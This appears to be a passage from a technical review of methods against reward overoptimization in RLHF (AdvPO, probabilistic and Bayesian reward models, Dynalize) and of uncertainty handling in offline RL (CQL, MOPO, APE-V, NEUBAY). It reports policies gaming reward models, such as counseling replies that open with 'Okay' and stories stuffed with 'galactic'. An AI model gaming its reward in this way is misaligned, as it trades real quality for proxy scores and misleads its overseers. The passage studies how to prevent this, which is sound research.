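Every reward model in an ensemble has to stay in memory and score each answer during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) use a single reward model instead in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They call their method adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO).

They start from an ordinary reward model, whose last layer multiplies an answer's embedding e by a vector of weights φ̂. They then run all the preferred and rejected answers in the training data through the model and compute

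$$M = \lambda I + \sum e\,e^\top$$

This is close to the Bayesian last layer in *RewardUQ*, except that the sum uses single answers rather than differences between them. The matrix defines which other weights are plausible, namely every φ that satisfies

$$\sqrt{(\phi - \hat\phi)^\top M (\phi - \hat\phi)} \le b$$

where b sets the size of the region. The region is narrow in directions that the training answers cover well and wide in directions they hardly cover.

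A penalty on each answer separately would find the plausible weights that give that answer its lowest score. The answer then loses b√(eᵀM⁻¹e). AdvPO looks for one set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. It also measures the policy against a set of reference answers, which may be written by people or generated by the starting policy. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the reference answers' average embedding. The worst case is then

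$$\min_\phi\, \phi^\top g = \hat\phi^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

The difference matters because only one set of weights can be right. Suppose the embedding has one entry for rhyme and one for unusual form, which is +1 for palindromes and −1 for acrostics. The data cover rhyme well and unusual forms hardly at all, so M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Let b be 1, and let all the poems rhyme equally, including the reference poems, which have ordinary form. A penalty on each answer then subtracts about 1 point from every palindrome and every acrostic. But if the reward model's weight on form is too high, it overrates palindromes and underrates acrostics by the same amount. If a policy writes equal numbers of each, these errors cancel and AdvPO subtracts nothing. If 80% of the poems are palindromes and the rest are acrostics, AdvPO subtracts 0.6 points on average, because each palindrome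 loses 1 point and each acrostic gains 1.

This is the kind of policy-wide penalty that Banerjee and Gopalan studied, without their assumption that errors on different outputs are independent. The training algorithm can still receive one number per answer. But the penalty in that number depends on the other answers the policy currently produces and has to be updated as the policy changes, so a reward model that scores each answer in isolation can't calculate it.

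Zhang and colleagues first checked whether their uncertainty estimate rises when the reward model goes wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO and compared the proxy reward with the score of a 13-billion-parameter gold model every ten steps. The uncertainty grew as the gap between the two scores widened, about as reliably as the disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models did. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap poorly, and for summaries the correlation was slightly negative. Unlike tests on fixed answers, this experiment provides evidence about answers that a policy finds by optimizing. However, both uncertainty and error increase during training, so some of the correlation may only reflect how long training has run.

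They then trained reward models on human comparisons and had GPT-4 and people judge the policies' answers. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the first method won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer against plain PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Penalty on each answer against an ensemble of three 3-billion models | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
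| AdvPO against plain PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO against a penalty on each answer | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO against an ensemble of three 7-billion models | 29.3 / 21.9 | 60 / 33 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The first row shows the cleanest test of an uncertainty penalty, because both policies used the same reward model and neither used reference answers. The penalty helped by a margin of 6.5 points on dialogue and 20 points on summaries.

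AdvPO's much larger margin on summaries comes in large part from the reference answers. Its 57-point lead over plain PPO shrinks to 16 when PPO also gets them. Without them, AdvPO loses to the full method by 57 points, the same margin as plain PPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this effect to the high quality of the reference summaries. In the dialogue data, where reference quality varies, the references made less difference.

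### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

A reward model can also learn to output a distribution of rewards for each answer. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then the usual Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both answers' distributions. Spreading out the rewards pulls this average towards 50%. The training loss is therefore lower when σ is small on comparisons the model gets right and large on those it gets wrong, so the model learns σ without any labels for uncertainty.

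During policy training, the researchers don't use σ directly as the penalty. They measure how far an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers that the policy has written:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{s}}\; e^{-d^2/(4s)}$$

Here d is the difference between the two means and s is the sum of the two variances. The researchers average this overlap over the stored answers, multiply the average by 10 and subtract the result from μ.

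The researchers used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with 8-billion-parameter reward models. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The table gives each method's highest win rate at any point in training, which is the result a developer would get by stopping at the best moment.

| Reward | Step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training | – | 14.6% |
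| One ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five reward models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five reward models, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five reward models, mean minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| One ordinary reward model trained on augmented data | 576 | 49.2% |
| Probabilistic reward model with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The result for ensembles was close to null. They let training continue for about 250 more steps before quality fell, but the best policy reached during training was at most slightly better than with a single ordinary reward model, and with two of the three rules it was slightly worse. Sun, Guo and colleagues had obtained similarly mixed results with the variance penalty.

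The probabilistic model did better by 5.6 points, but it's doubtful that this gain comes from avoiding uncertain answers. The overlap, and therefore the penalty, is largest for answers with typical scores. If every σ is 1, an answer whose mean equals all the others' loses 10 points, while an answer three points above them loses only 3.2, so its lead grows from three points to almost ten. Pessimism about unusually high scores would shrink that lead. Sun, Cheng and colleagues did find that the average overlap was higher on mathematics, law and foreign-language data than on familiar chats, while ensemble disagreement hardly differed between them. But subtracting σ itself, a more direct use of the uncertainty, worked less well. Without a penalty, the method performed about as well as an ordinary reward model, and with a penalty weight of 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

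*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty from a similar worst-case argument to Zhang and colleagues'. If the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features h, and the error in the weights is bounded by a constant B, then the worst case lowers the answer's reward by at most

$$\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$$

Here Σ describes how the features vary across the outputs of the model before reinforcement learning, when it has been trained only on example answers. The final penalty measures features from a reference point instead of from zero. Zhang and colleagues build the corresponding matrix from the answers that people compared, so their penalty is large where preference data are scarce. The penalty here is large where the policy has moved away from its earlier behaviour, like a KL penalty measured in features rather than probabilities.

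### A Bayesian reward model that sends a plain score

Modelling uncertainty can also improve the reward model itself, so that the policy optimizer receives an ordinary score and no penalty is needed later. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as a sum of factors. Each answer activates some of the factors, and each factor has one weight for the whole dataset. Activations and weights cannot be negative, and training treats both as random quantities with priors that favour values near zero. A factor that explains few human choices should therefore end up with almost no weight.

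On comparisons in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 for an ordinary reward model to 0.12. This drop addresses an error that ensembles tend to share. The extra layer added 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

The policy results are much less consistent. Duan and colleagues trained two policies of 8 billion parameters with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. The first policy's average rose from 67.5% to 75.0%. About 94% of that gain came from two benchmarks, and on one of them, a trivia quiz, accuracy jumped from 33% to 72%. Training on preferences can hardly have taught the policy so many facts, so it probably changed how the policy presented its answers. The second policy's average rose only from 62.1% to 62.3%, and four of five comparison methods did better. InfoRM,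 an earlier information-theoretic reward model, produced no gain for either policy. (These averages come from the eight individual scores. The averages that Duan and colleagues print for the starting policies and the comparison methods are lower than those scores imply, which makes their own method look better.)

On difficult user requests, GPT-4.1 compared the first policy's answers with those of the policy's starting model. It preferred the policy's answers 50% of the time and the starting model's 22% of the time. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and, on average, preferred the policy's answers 51% of the time and the starting model's 31% of the time. These comparisons show that training helped, but they don't show that the Bayesian reward model helped, because they included no policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

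### Equal computing costs and independent judges

For the same amount of compute, the alternative to an ensemble of five reward models is a single model about five times as large. Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing the two. Their single 7-billion-parameter model, with a penalty on each answer, beat an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. The smaller models came from a different reproduction of the same language model family, so size may not be the only reason. Still, Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models raise the gold score, and none of these experiments showed that an ensemble is a better use of the same compute.

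The choice of judge can also hide failures. *Helping or Herding?* mainly used a T5 evaluator trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models it was checking. It found more reward hacking when it used PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' gold and proxy models both came from the LLaMA family. If related models both overrate confident wording, for example, that wording will raise the gold score too, and overoptimization will look milder than it is.

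Coste and colleagues took their gold model from outside the proxies' family, but that model supplied the labels, so the labels were correct by definition apart from random flips. Experiments with a gold model therefore can't include the biases that real annotators share, which ensembles are least likely to detect. This may partly explain why penalties looked so much better in 2023 than in later tests with human data.

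Most of the policies were also small by current standards, at 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. None of the researchers told a policy anything about its reward, so the experiments can't show how a policy would behave if it were told how reliable its reward model was.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, still lists among the field's most important open problems the question of when optimizing a proxy is safe.

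### Penalties written during training

A developer can look for behaviour that a reward model wrongly rewards, instead of estimating where the model might be wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with a method called Dynalize.

Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, along with their reward scores and a note of whether each scored above or below its group's average. It looks for flaws that appear in the high-scoring answers and describes at most one new flaw, which has to appear in at least two groups. A second check rejects the description if an existing penalty already covers it. Another language model, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, then checks every new answer against the list. The reward for an answer is

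$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

A penalty is removed from the list when no sampled answer triggers it. The list isn't part of the policy's input, and the training algorithm still receives a single number.

The training algorithm compares each answer's score with its group's average, so a penalty works only while some answers avoid the flaw. If all 16 answers to a prompt begin with "Okay", the penalty lowers every score and the average by half a point, and the update doesn't change. It therefore helps to find a flaw before every answer has it.

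Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on two tasks. In one, it acted as a mental health counselor, with a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories, with a reward model fitted to readers' preferences. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counseling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| Training | Counseling: best | Counseling: end | Stories: best | Stories: end |
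|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

(The figures for the end are averages over steps 150 to 200.)

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. Policies trained with penalties ended with a lower score from the reward model but higher benchmark scores. Early stopping can't account for the whole benefit, because the best policy trained with penalties also beat the best policy trained without them.

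GLM 5.2 found 20 flaws in the counseling answers and 15 in the stories. Some were habits that would be harmless in a single answer. With the reward model alone, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". With penalties, "Okay" spread the same way until a penalty described it, and then became less common. The policy's private reasoning also changed, although the reward model didn't score it. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

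Some penalties on the list overlap despite the check for duplicates. Five of the 20 counseling penalties concern explanations the patient didn't ask for, such as a lecture on how an exercise works. If all five were active, one such explanation could lower an answer's score by 2.5 points.

GLM 5.2 also scored both benchmarks, so it may have been rewarding the absence of flaws it had itself identified. To check this, the researchers had two other language models score the same counseling conversations. The advantage at the end of training was 0.45 points according to GLM 5.2, and 0.46 and 0.64 according to the other two. Only GLM 5.2 scored the stories, and no humans judged either benchmark. The counseling data and reward model are private.

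The comparison also doesn't show which part of the method matters. Baldo and colleagues compared the method only with training on the reward model alone. They didn't test an ensemble, an uncertainty penalty, or simply adding GLM 5.2's overall rating of each answer to the reward. Dynalize uses evidence from two capable language models that read the text, so it can catch flaws that a whole ensemble of reward models would reward. However, it requires an extra judgment on every answer and can act only on flaws that have already appeared.

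The problem also appeared in another experiment with longer conversations. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model received the earlier replies each time, so it could in principle have given a lower score to a counselor who began every reply the same way. Quality still rose and then fell with the reward model alone, but it stayed high with evolving penalties.

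Finally, the researchers tried to repair the counseling reward model. They took answers from the training run and, for the same prompt, paired high-scoring answers that triggered no penalty with answers that triggered at least one. They added about 15,000 of these comparisons to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. This time GLM 5.2 found mostly different flaws, because the reward model had learned about the old exploits from the new comparisons and the policy found others.

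## Offline reinforcement learning: penalizing uncertainty or showing it to the policy

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning train policies for simulated robots and video games from a fixed record of past behaviour, so they have long had to deal with estimates that fail where the record has little data. At first they mostly penalized uncertainty during training. Since 2022, some have also trained policies that take a description of the remaining uncertainty as an input.

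### Values that no data can correct

An offline dataset is a list of steps. Each step records a state (such as the position and speed of a robot's joints), the action the robot took, the reward it received and the state that followed. From these steps, many algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates all the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. They repeatedly move each estimate towards a target made from the recorded reward r and the estimates for the next state s′:

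$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose a delivery robot's data contain many left turns at a certain junction, each worth about 5, and no right turns. The value function is a neural network, so it still outputs a value for a right turn, say 8. The training target uses the maximum value over actions, so the state just before the junction gets a value of 7.9 instead of about 5, and the error spreads back along every route that leads there. An estimate that was too low would do much less harm, because the maximum would exclude it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that a robot learning by practice would try the right turn and correct the estimate, but with a fixed dataset the error remains. The same problem of lucky estimates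 motivates the pessimism theorem, but here each estimate also depends on others.

A policy trained against a reward model is in a similar position, since optimization finds the answers the reward model scores too highly and no new comparisons correct those scores. But in robotics the dynamics, meaning which state follows an action, are often as uncertain as the rewards, while a language model's next state is just the text so far with the new words appended. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematical reasoning this way. For a language model, only the reward is uncertain until a user or a tool replies. GRPO also learns no value function, so a reward model's error about one poem can't spread through a chain of value estimates.

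### A penalty for model uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the policy practise in a learned simulation:

1. Several neural networks learn from the dataset to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Starting from a recorded state, the policy acts for a few steps inside this learned model.
3. The algorithm subtracts λu(s, a) from each reward, where u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model is about that step. In practice, u comes from the variance that the networks predict.
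4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using both recorded and simulated steps.

Without the third step, the policy might learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by driving through a wall that the model fails to predict.

The penalty comes from a lower bound on the policy's true return, η(π). Let G(s, a) be the amount by which the learned model overstates the value of the next state. Then

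$$\eta(\pi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\, G(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over what the policy would do in the learned model. Nobody can calculate G without knowing the true dynamics. However, G can't be larger than the largest possible value, c, times the distance between the predicted and the true probabilities of the next state. If u is at least that distance, then replacing γG with γcu can only lower the total. The penalized return is therefore never higher than the true return, so a policy that does well in the penalized simulation also does well in reality.

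This guarantee requires a very large penalty. If rewards go up to 1 and γ is 0.99, values go up to 100 and λ is 99. If a model puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next states, the penalty is 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a single step. The guarantee also requires an upper bound on the model's error, but Yu and colleagues use a heuristic estimate instead.

The proof assumes that the reward function is known. In ordinary text generation, the dynamics are known instead, so G is zero and the proof requires no penalty, however wrong the reward model is. A similar guarantee for rewards would be that if u is at least as large as the reward model's error on every answer, subtracting u never leaves an answer overrated. But u would then have to cover the errors that all the reward models share, which disagreement between the models doesn't measure.

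A related method, MOReL, ends the simulation when its models disagree too much. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty has an advantage over this rule because it lets the policy pass through a few uncertain states and return to familiar ones. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such features as interchangeable parts that a developer can combine in one algorithm.

### Lower values for unseen actions

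Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, needs neither a simulation nor an estimate of uncertainty. It adds a term to the loss that the value function minimizes:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

The last part is the usual fit to the targets. The first part lowers the values of actions that the current policy π would choose and raises the values of actions in the data, which came from a behaviour policy π_β. If the value function is a simple table, setting the derivative to zero gives

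$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose 90% of the recorded turns at the junction go left and 10% go right, while the current policy chooses each half the time. With α = 1, the value of a right turn drops by 4 and the value of a left turn rises by 0.44. Averaged over the policy's choices, the value drops by about 1.8. Kumar and colleagues prove that this average adjustment never raises the value and that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value. Individual estimates, such as the one for a left turn, can still be too high.

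The deduction is 4 whether the data contain 10 right turns out of 100 or 100,000 out of a million, although the second dataset leaves hardly any doubt about the value of a right turn. The α needed for the guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, but someone has to choose it. In this respect, CQL is closer to the KL penalty than to an uncertainty penalty, because CQL and the KL penalty both depend on how much more often the policy takes an action than a reference does.

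One version of CQL replaces the first average with a soft maximum over all actions, which lowers the highest estimates most. Adding CQL to an existing algorithm takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

### Benchmark scores and the choice of uncertainty measure

The most common test is D4RL, a collection of datasets for simulated tasks. In its locomotion part, three simple robots have to run or hop. Random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. The table averages the three robots' scores, as collected in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025). VIPO, a 2025 method, had the highest overall average of the conservative methods listed in that paper.

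| Source of the data | CQL | MOPO | VIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 14.0 | 25.9 | 32.0 |
| A half-trained policy | 62.8 | 73.3 | 93.6 |
| That policy's whole training history | 69.5 | 87.1 | 95.1 |
| A half-trained policy and an expert | 100.3 | 95.1 | 113.6 |
| All 12 datasets | 61.6 | 70.3 | 83.6 |

MOPO does better than CQL except when the data include an expert's actions. Unlike CQL, MOPO also trains its policy in a simulation, so this result doesn't show that measuring uncertainty helps.

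Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the theory measures a model's uncertainty by its distance from the true dynamics, while the algorithms use various heuristics that hardly anyone had compared. They compared these heuristics and examined how each interacts with the number of models and the length of the simulated runs.

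Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried using the last layer of a neural network to estimate how often each action appeared in the data, with a formula much like the one for Bayesian last layers in reward models. The estimates were meant to separate the recorded actions in a state from unrecorded ones, but didn't do so well enough. Estimates of how often each state appeared were more reliable, so the researchers used those.

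Disagreement between learned dynamics models can be a good guide to their prediction error. On one dataset, Ni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between the models' disagreement and their accumulated prediction error. For language reward models, Gleave and Irving found at most 0.36. The two experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but success with robots doesn't guarantee a useful uncertainty estimate for text.

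Conservative methods are still improving. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) estimates values from several recorded steps at a time instead of one. This keeps the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy and reduces excessive pessimism. Kim and Oh prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, and it scored higher on D4RL than existing single-step methods.

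### When the policy should know what it doesn't know

All these methods produce a policy that responds only to the current state. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake when the data leave several possibilities open. One example is a driver who knows the main road well but has little data on a shortcut.

Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and the shortcut takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 60 if it is jammed, with equal probability. A cautious policy takes the main road, and so does a policy that commits to one route and minimizes the average time, because the shortcut averages 35 minutes. But a driver who tries the shortcut can see after 5 minutes whether it is jammed and, if so, spend 5 minutes driving back and then take the main road. This trip takes 10 minutes if the shortcut is clear and 40 if it is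 jammed, an average of 25.

| Plan | Clear | Jammed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shortcut, whatever happens | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Shortcut, turning back if jammed | 10 | 40 | 25 |

A policy that receives only its location can't follow the third plan. When it returns to the junction, it receives the same input as at the start, so it takes the shortcut again. It needs another input that records what it has learned. The cautious policy still has the best worst case, at 30 minutes compared with 40.

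Ghosh and colleagues show what this input has to contain. Let D be the dataset, M an environment that might be the real one, and h everything the policy has observed since the start of the episode. The relative belief is the factor by which those observations have changed the probability of M:

$$b(h)(M) = \frac{P(M \mid h, D)}{P(M \mid D)}$$

In the driving example, the relative belief starts at 1 for both "clear" and "jammed". Once the driver sees the traffic jam, it becomes 0 for "clear" and 2 for "jammed". According to the proposition, a policy can achieve the highest expected return, averaged over the environments that the data allow, using only the current state and the relative belief.

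The proof treats the identity of the environment as a hidden part of the state. A standard result for problems with hidden states is that the best policy needs only the probability of each possible full state, given what it has observed. Here that probability is

$$P(s, M \mid h) = \mathbf{1}[s = s(h)]\; b(h)(M)\; P(M \mid D)$$

where s(h) is the current state. The last factor was fixed before the episode began, so the current state and the relative belief together determine the whole distribution. Nothing else in the history can help.

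Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy without this input can do far worse. For example, an agent might have to leave a corridor in as few steps as possible, when the exit is equally likely to be n steps to the left or n steps to the right. An adaptive policy walks right and, if it finds no exit, turns round and walks to the other end. It needs n or 3n steps, so 2n on average. A policy that knows only its position has to choose left or right with fixed probabilities at each point, and it needs at least n²/2 steps on average. For n = 100, that is 200 steps against at least 5,000. Pessimism doesn't help, because the policy still can't remember which end it has already checked.

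### Experiments with adaptive policies

Calculating exact beliefs about environments is rarely feasible, so Ghosh and colleagues' method, APE-V, approximates them with an ensemble of value functions. Each member stands for one hypothesis about the environment, and the members' weights, which start equal, represent the belief. During training, the policy receives randomly chosen weights and learns to maximize the average of the members' values under those weights. After deployment, APE-V updates the weights at each step by comparing each member's prediction with the outcome. If a member assigned an action a value of 10, but the reward received plus that member's value for the next state comes to 4, its weight falls.

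In one experiment, an agent had to leave a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. Whether a photograph showed an aeroplane, car, ship or truck indicated which door that was. The agent could misclassify unfamiliar photographs. When it did, a policy without memory kept pushing at the same locked door until time ran out, while APE-V tried another door. APE-V often succeeded even when only one of its five value functions had classified the photograph correctly.

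The cautious policy in this experiment, which subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean, did worse than a single value function and tended to stand still. Suppose two value functions rate going right at 10 and 0, going up at 0 and 10, and standing still at 4 and 4. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the score of either move from 5 to at most 0, while standing still keeps its 4, so the policy stands still even though this achieves nothing.

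Ghosh and colleagues also applied the belief weights to value functions trained without them. This helped a lot, but less than training with beliefs from the start. The policy trained with beliefs learned to try nearby doors first, instead of crossing the room to the most likely one.

The other results were more modest. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new mazes, compared with 75% for both a cautious ensemble and a single value function. With 200 training mazes, it solved 31%, compared with 23% for the ensemble and 24% for the single value function. On four of five D4RL datasets, it scored 0.7 to 4.2 points higher than the pessimistic method it was based on, and on the fifth it scored 3.3 points lower. Ghosh and colleagues call this improvement relatively minor, and suggest it is because these datasets seldom leave several distinct hypotheses for the policy to choose between.

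### Confidence as an input

The method of Hong and colleagues gives the value function a single number, δ, that sets how cautious its estimates are. Q(s, a, δ) is the highest value that the true one will exceed with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so a smaller δ means more caution. In the simplest case, the method subtracts

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}$$

where n(s, a) is the number of times the action appears in the data. Suppose a familiar action has an estimated value of 1.0 from 25 records and an unusual one has 2.0 from a single record. With α = 1 and δ = 0.5, they are worth 0.83 and 1.17, so the policy takes the unusual action. With δ = 0.05, they are worth 0.65 and 0.27, so it takes the familiar one.

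An ordinary conservative method fixes δ before training. Here, a single network learns the values for every δ, and the policy selects a level after deployment, giving more weight to those whose predictions agree with the rewards and states it observes. If caution proves unnecessary, the policy becomes less conservative without any change to its parameters.

The first experiment used a small grid with lava. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time in training but only 15% of the time in the test, so short routes near the lava were safer than the data suggested. With a strong penalty, CQL kept to the longer route that was common in the data. The adaptive policy became less cautious over ten attempts and found the shorter one.

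The next experiments used 17 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 100 matches an early deep learning agent. The datasets were a random 1% of that agent's training history, a random 5%, and the first 10%, when the agent still played badly.

| Data | CQL | Ordinary ensemble, adaptive weights | Confidence as input, fixed | Confidence as input, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 56.9 | 15.2 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
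| Random 5% | 105.7 | 57.2 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% | 65.8 | 75.3 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

The difference between the last two columns is the benefit of adjusting caution after deployment. This benefit is 3 to 4 points on the random samples, well within the margin of error, and 13 points on the poor data, where the 95% intervals don't overlap. Adaptive weights did little for the ordinary ensemble, which scored about the same as REM, an existing ensemble method that doesn't adapt. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble's members being too alike, since a policy gains little from hypotheses that all lead to the same actions.

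Caution in the first stage of training can also limit what a policy learns later. In a second stage, the policies continued training by playing five of the games. In *Asterix*, the CQL policy improved from 19 to 53, while the confidence-conditioned policy, which now also used optimistic estimates to decide what to try, improved from 26 to 160. The confidence-conditioned policy had the highest final score in four of the five games.

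### Bayesian methods without a penalty

Until recently, most methods in this tradition kept some penalty because value estimates grew out of control without one. The 2025 work by Ni and colleagues removes it. They illustrate the idea with two slot machines. In the data, the first machine pays out half the time and the second has never been played. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty plays the first machine forever, while an agent that maximizes its average return tries the second a few times and stays with it if it pays better. If every payout rate for the second machine is equally likely, an agent that knew the rate would win 62.5% of its plays on average instead of 50%. Over 100 plays, that is 12.5 extra wins, more than enough to make up for any wins lost in a few trial plays.

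Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment and picks one at random for each simulated run. The policy isn't told which model it is in, but it can learn to infer this from its memory of all the states, actions and rewards so far. The runs are unusually long, which reduces the effect of overestimated values. An overestimate at the end of a run of H steps is multiplied by γ^H in the value of the first step, and this factor is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY uses uncertainty to decide when to end a run rather than to lower rewards, stopping when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Stopping runs much earlier lowered its average score on the D4RL locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5.

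That average of 80.1 is slightly below VIPO's 83.6, and the whole difference comes from one dataset, on which NEUBAY scored 54.2 and VIPO 107.7. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on that dataset to 105.8. On the other eleven, NEUBAY without the penalty averaged 82.5 and VIPO 81.4. NEUBAY did less well elsewhere, scoring 28.8 in mazes where an ant-like robot has to find a goal, against 64.9 for the best method that learns a model. Across all 33 datasets, it was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 with poor data or moderately broad coverage, and on only 3 of the 15 with decent but narrow data.

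The researchers also changed one feature at a time, which separates the effect of penalizing uncertainty from the effect of letting the policy respond to it. For the last two benchmarks, this table includes only the tasks on which NEUBAY scored above zero.

| Benchmark | Memory, no penalty | No memory, no penalty | Memory, small penalty | Memory, large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 tasks) | 80.1 | 75.8 | 79.8 | 57.4 |
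| NeoRL locomotion (9 tasks) | 64.7 | 66.8 | 61.5 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 34.1 |
| Ant mazes (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 12.0 |

Memory was essential in the mazes, moderately useful in two benchmarks and slightly harmful in NeoRL, whose data cover a narrower range of behaviour. Ni and colleagues tested the penalties with the settings that worked best without a penalty, so the penalties might have done better with proper tuning. They had chosen those settings by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a developer who has only a fixed dataset.

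The number of models mattered too. With 5 models instead of 100, the D4RL average fell to 65.9. Most reward model ensembles that researchers have tested on language models had three to five members.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) generalize from these results in a position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a policy will keep learning after offline training, the training should produce an adaptive prior, meaning a policy that is ready to improve. Such a policy needs a memory of what has happened, some probability of trying actions whose value the data leave uncertain, and the ability to try something else when one of them fails. They warn that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both narrow a language model's range of behaviour, which makes a good but rare behaviour hard to recover later.

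The paper contains no new experiments and acknowledges that the direct evidence comes mainly from toy problems and modified tasks. Because few benchmarks measure whether a policy improves with experience, it proposes scoring policies over several consecutive episodes. It accepts that conservatism suits high-stakes uses and that an adaptive policy can be moderately conservative.

### What transfers to language models

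In all these experiments, the adaptive policy gained because it observed something that contradicted one of its hypotheses. That cannot happen if the hypotheses differ only in the reward and the policy never observes a reward. Every hypothesis then predicts the same observations for any given choice of actions, so P(M | h, D) equals P(M | D) and the relative belief remains 1 for every hypothesis. The additional input never changes, and the best policy is the one that maximizes the mean reward. In this case, Ghosh and colleagues' proposition agrees with Ramachandran and Amir's result.

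A language model writing a goldfish poem is in that situation. Its reward model may be badly wrong about palindromes, but nothing the policy writes will reveal this, because the policy is never shown its training scores and there is usually no score after deployment.

*Beyond Markovian* applies the Bayesian approach to mathematical reasoning and has the same limitation. In its main example, a problem has four equally likely answers. A policy that commits to one is right a quarter of the time. A policy that tries them in turn and observes a reward at the correct one is always right, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to reach an answer. But without that reward, the second policy would also be right only a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is unavailable at test time, so their trained model has to estimate its progress from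 the text alone.

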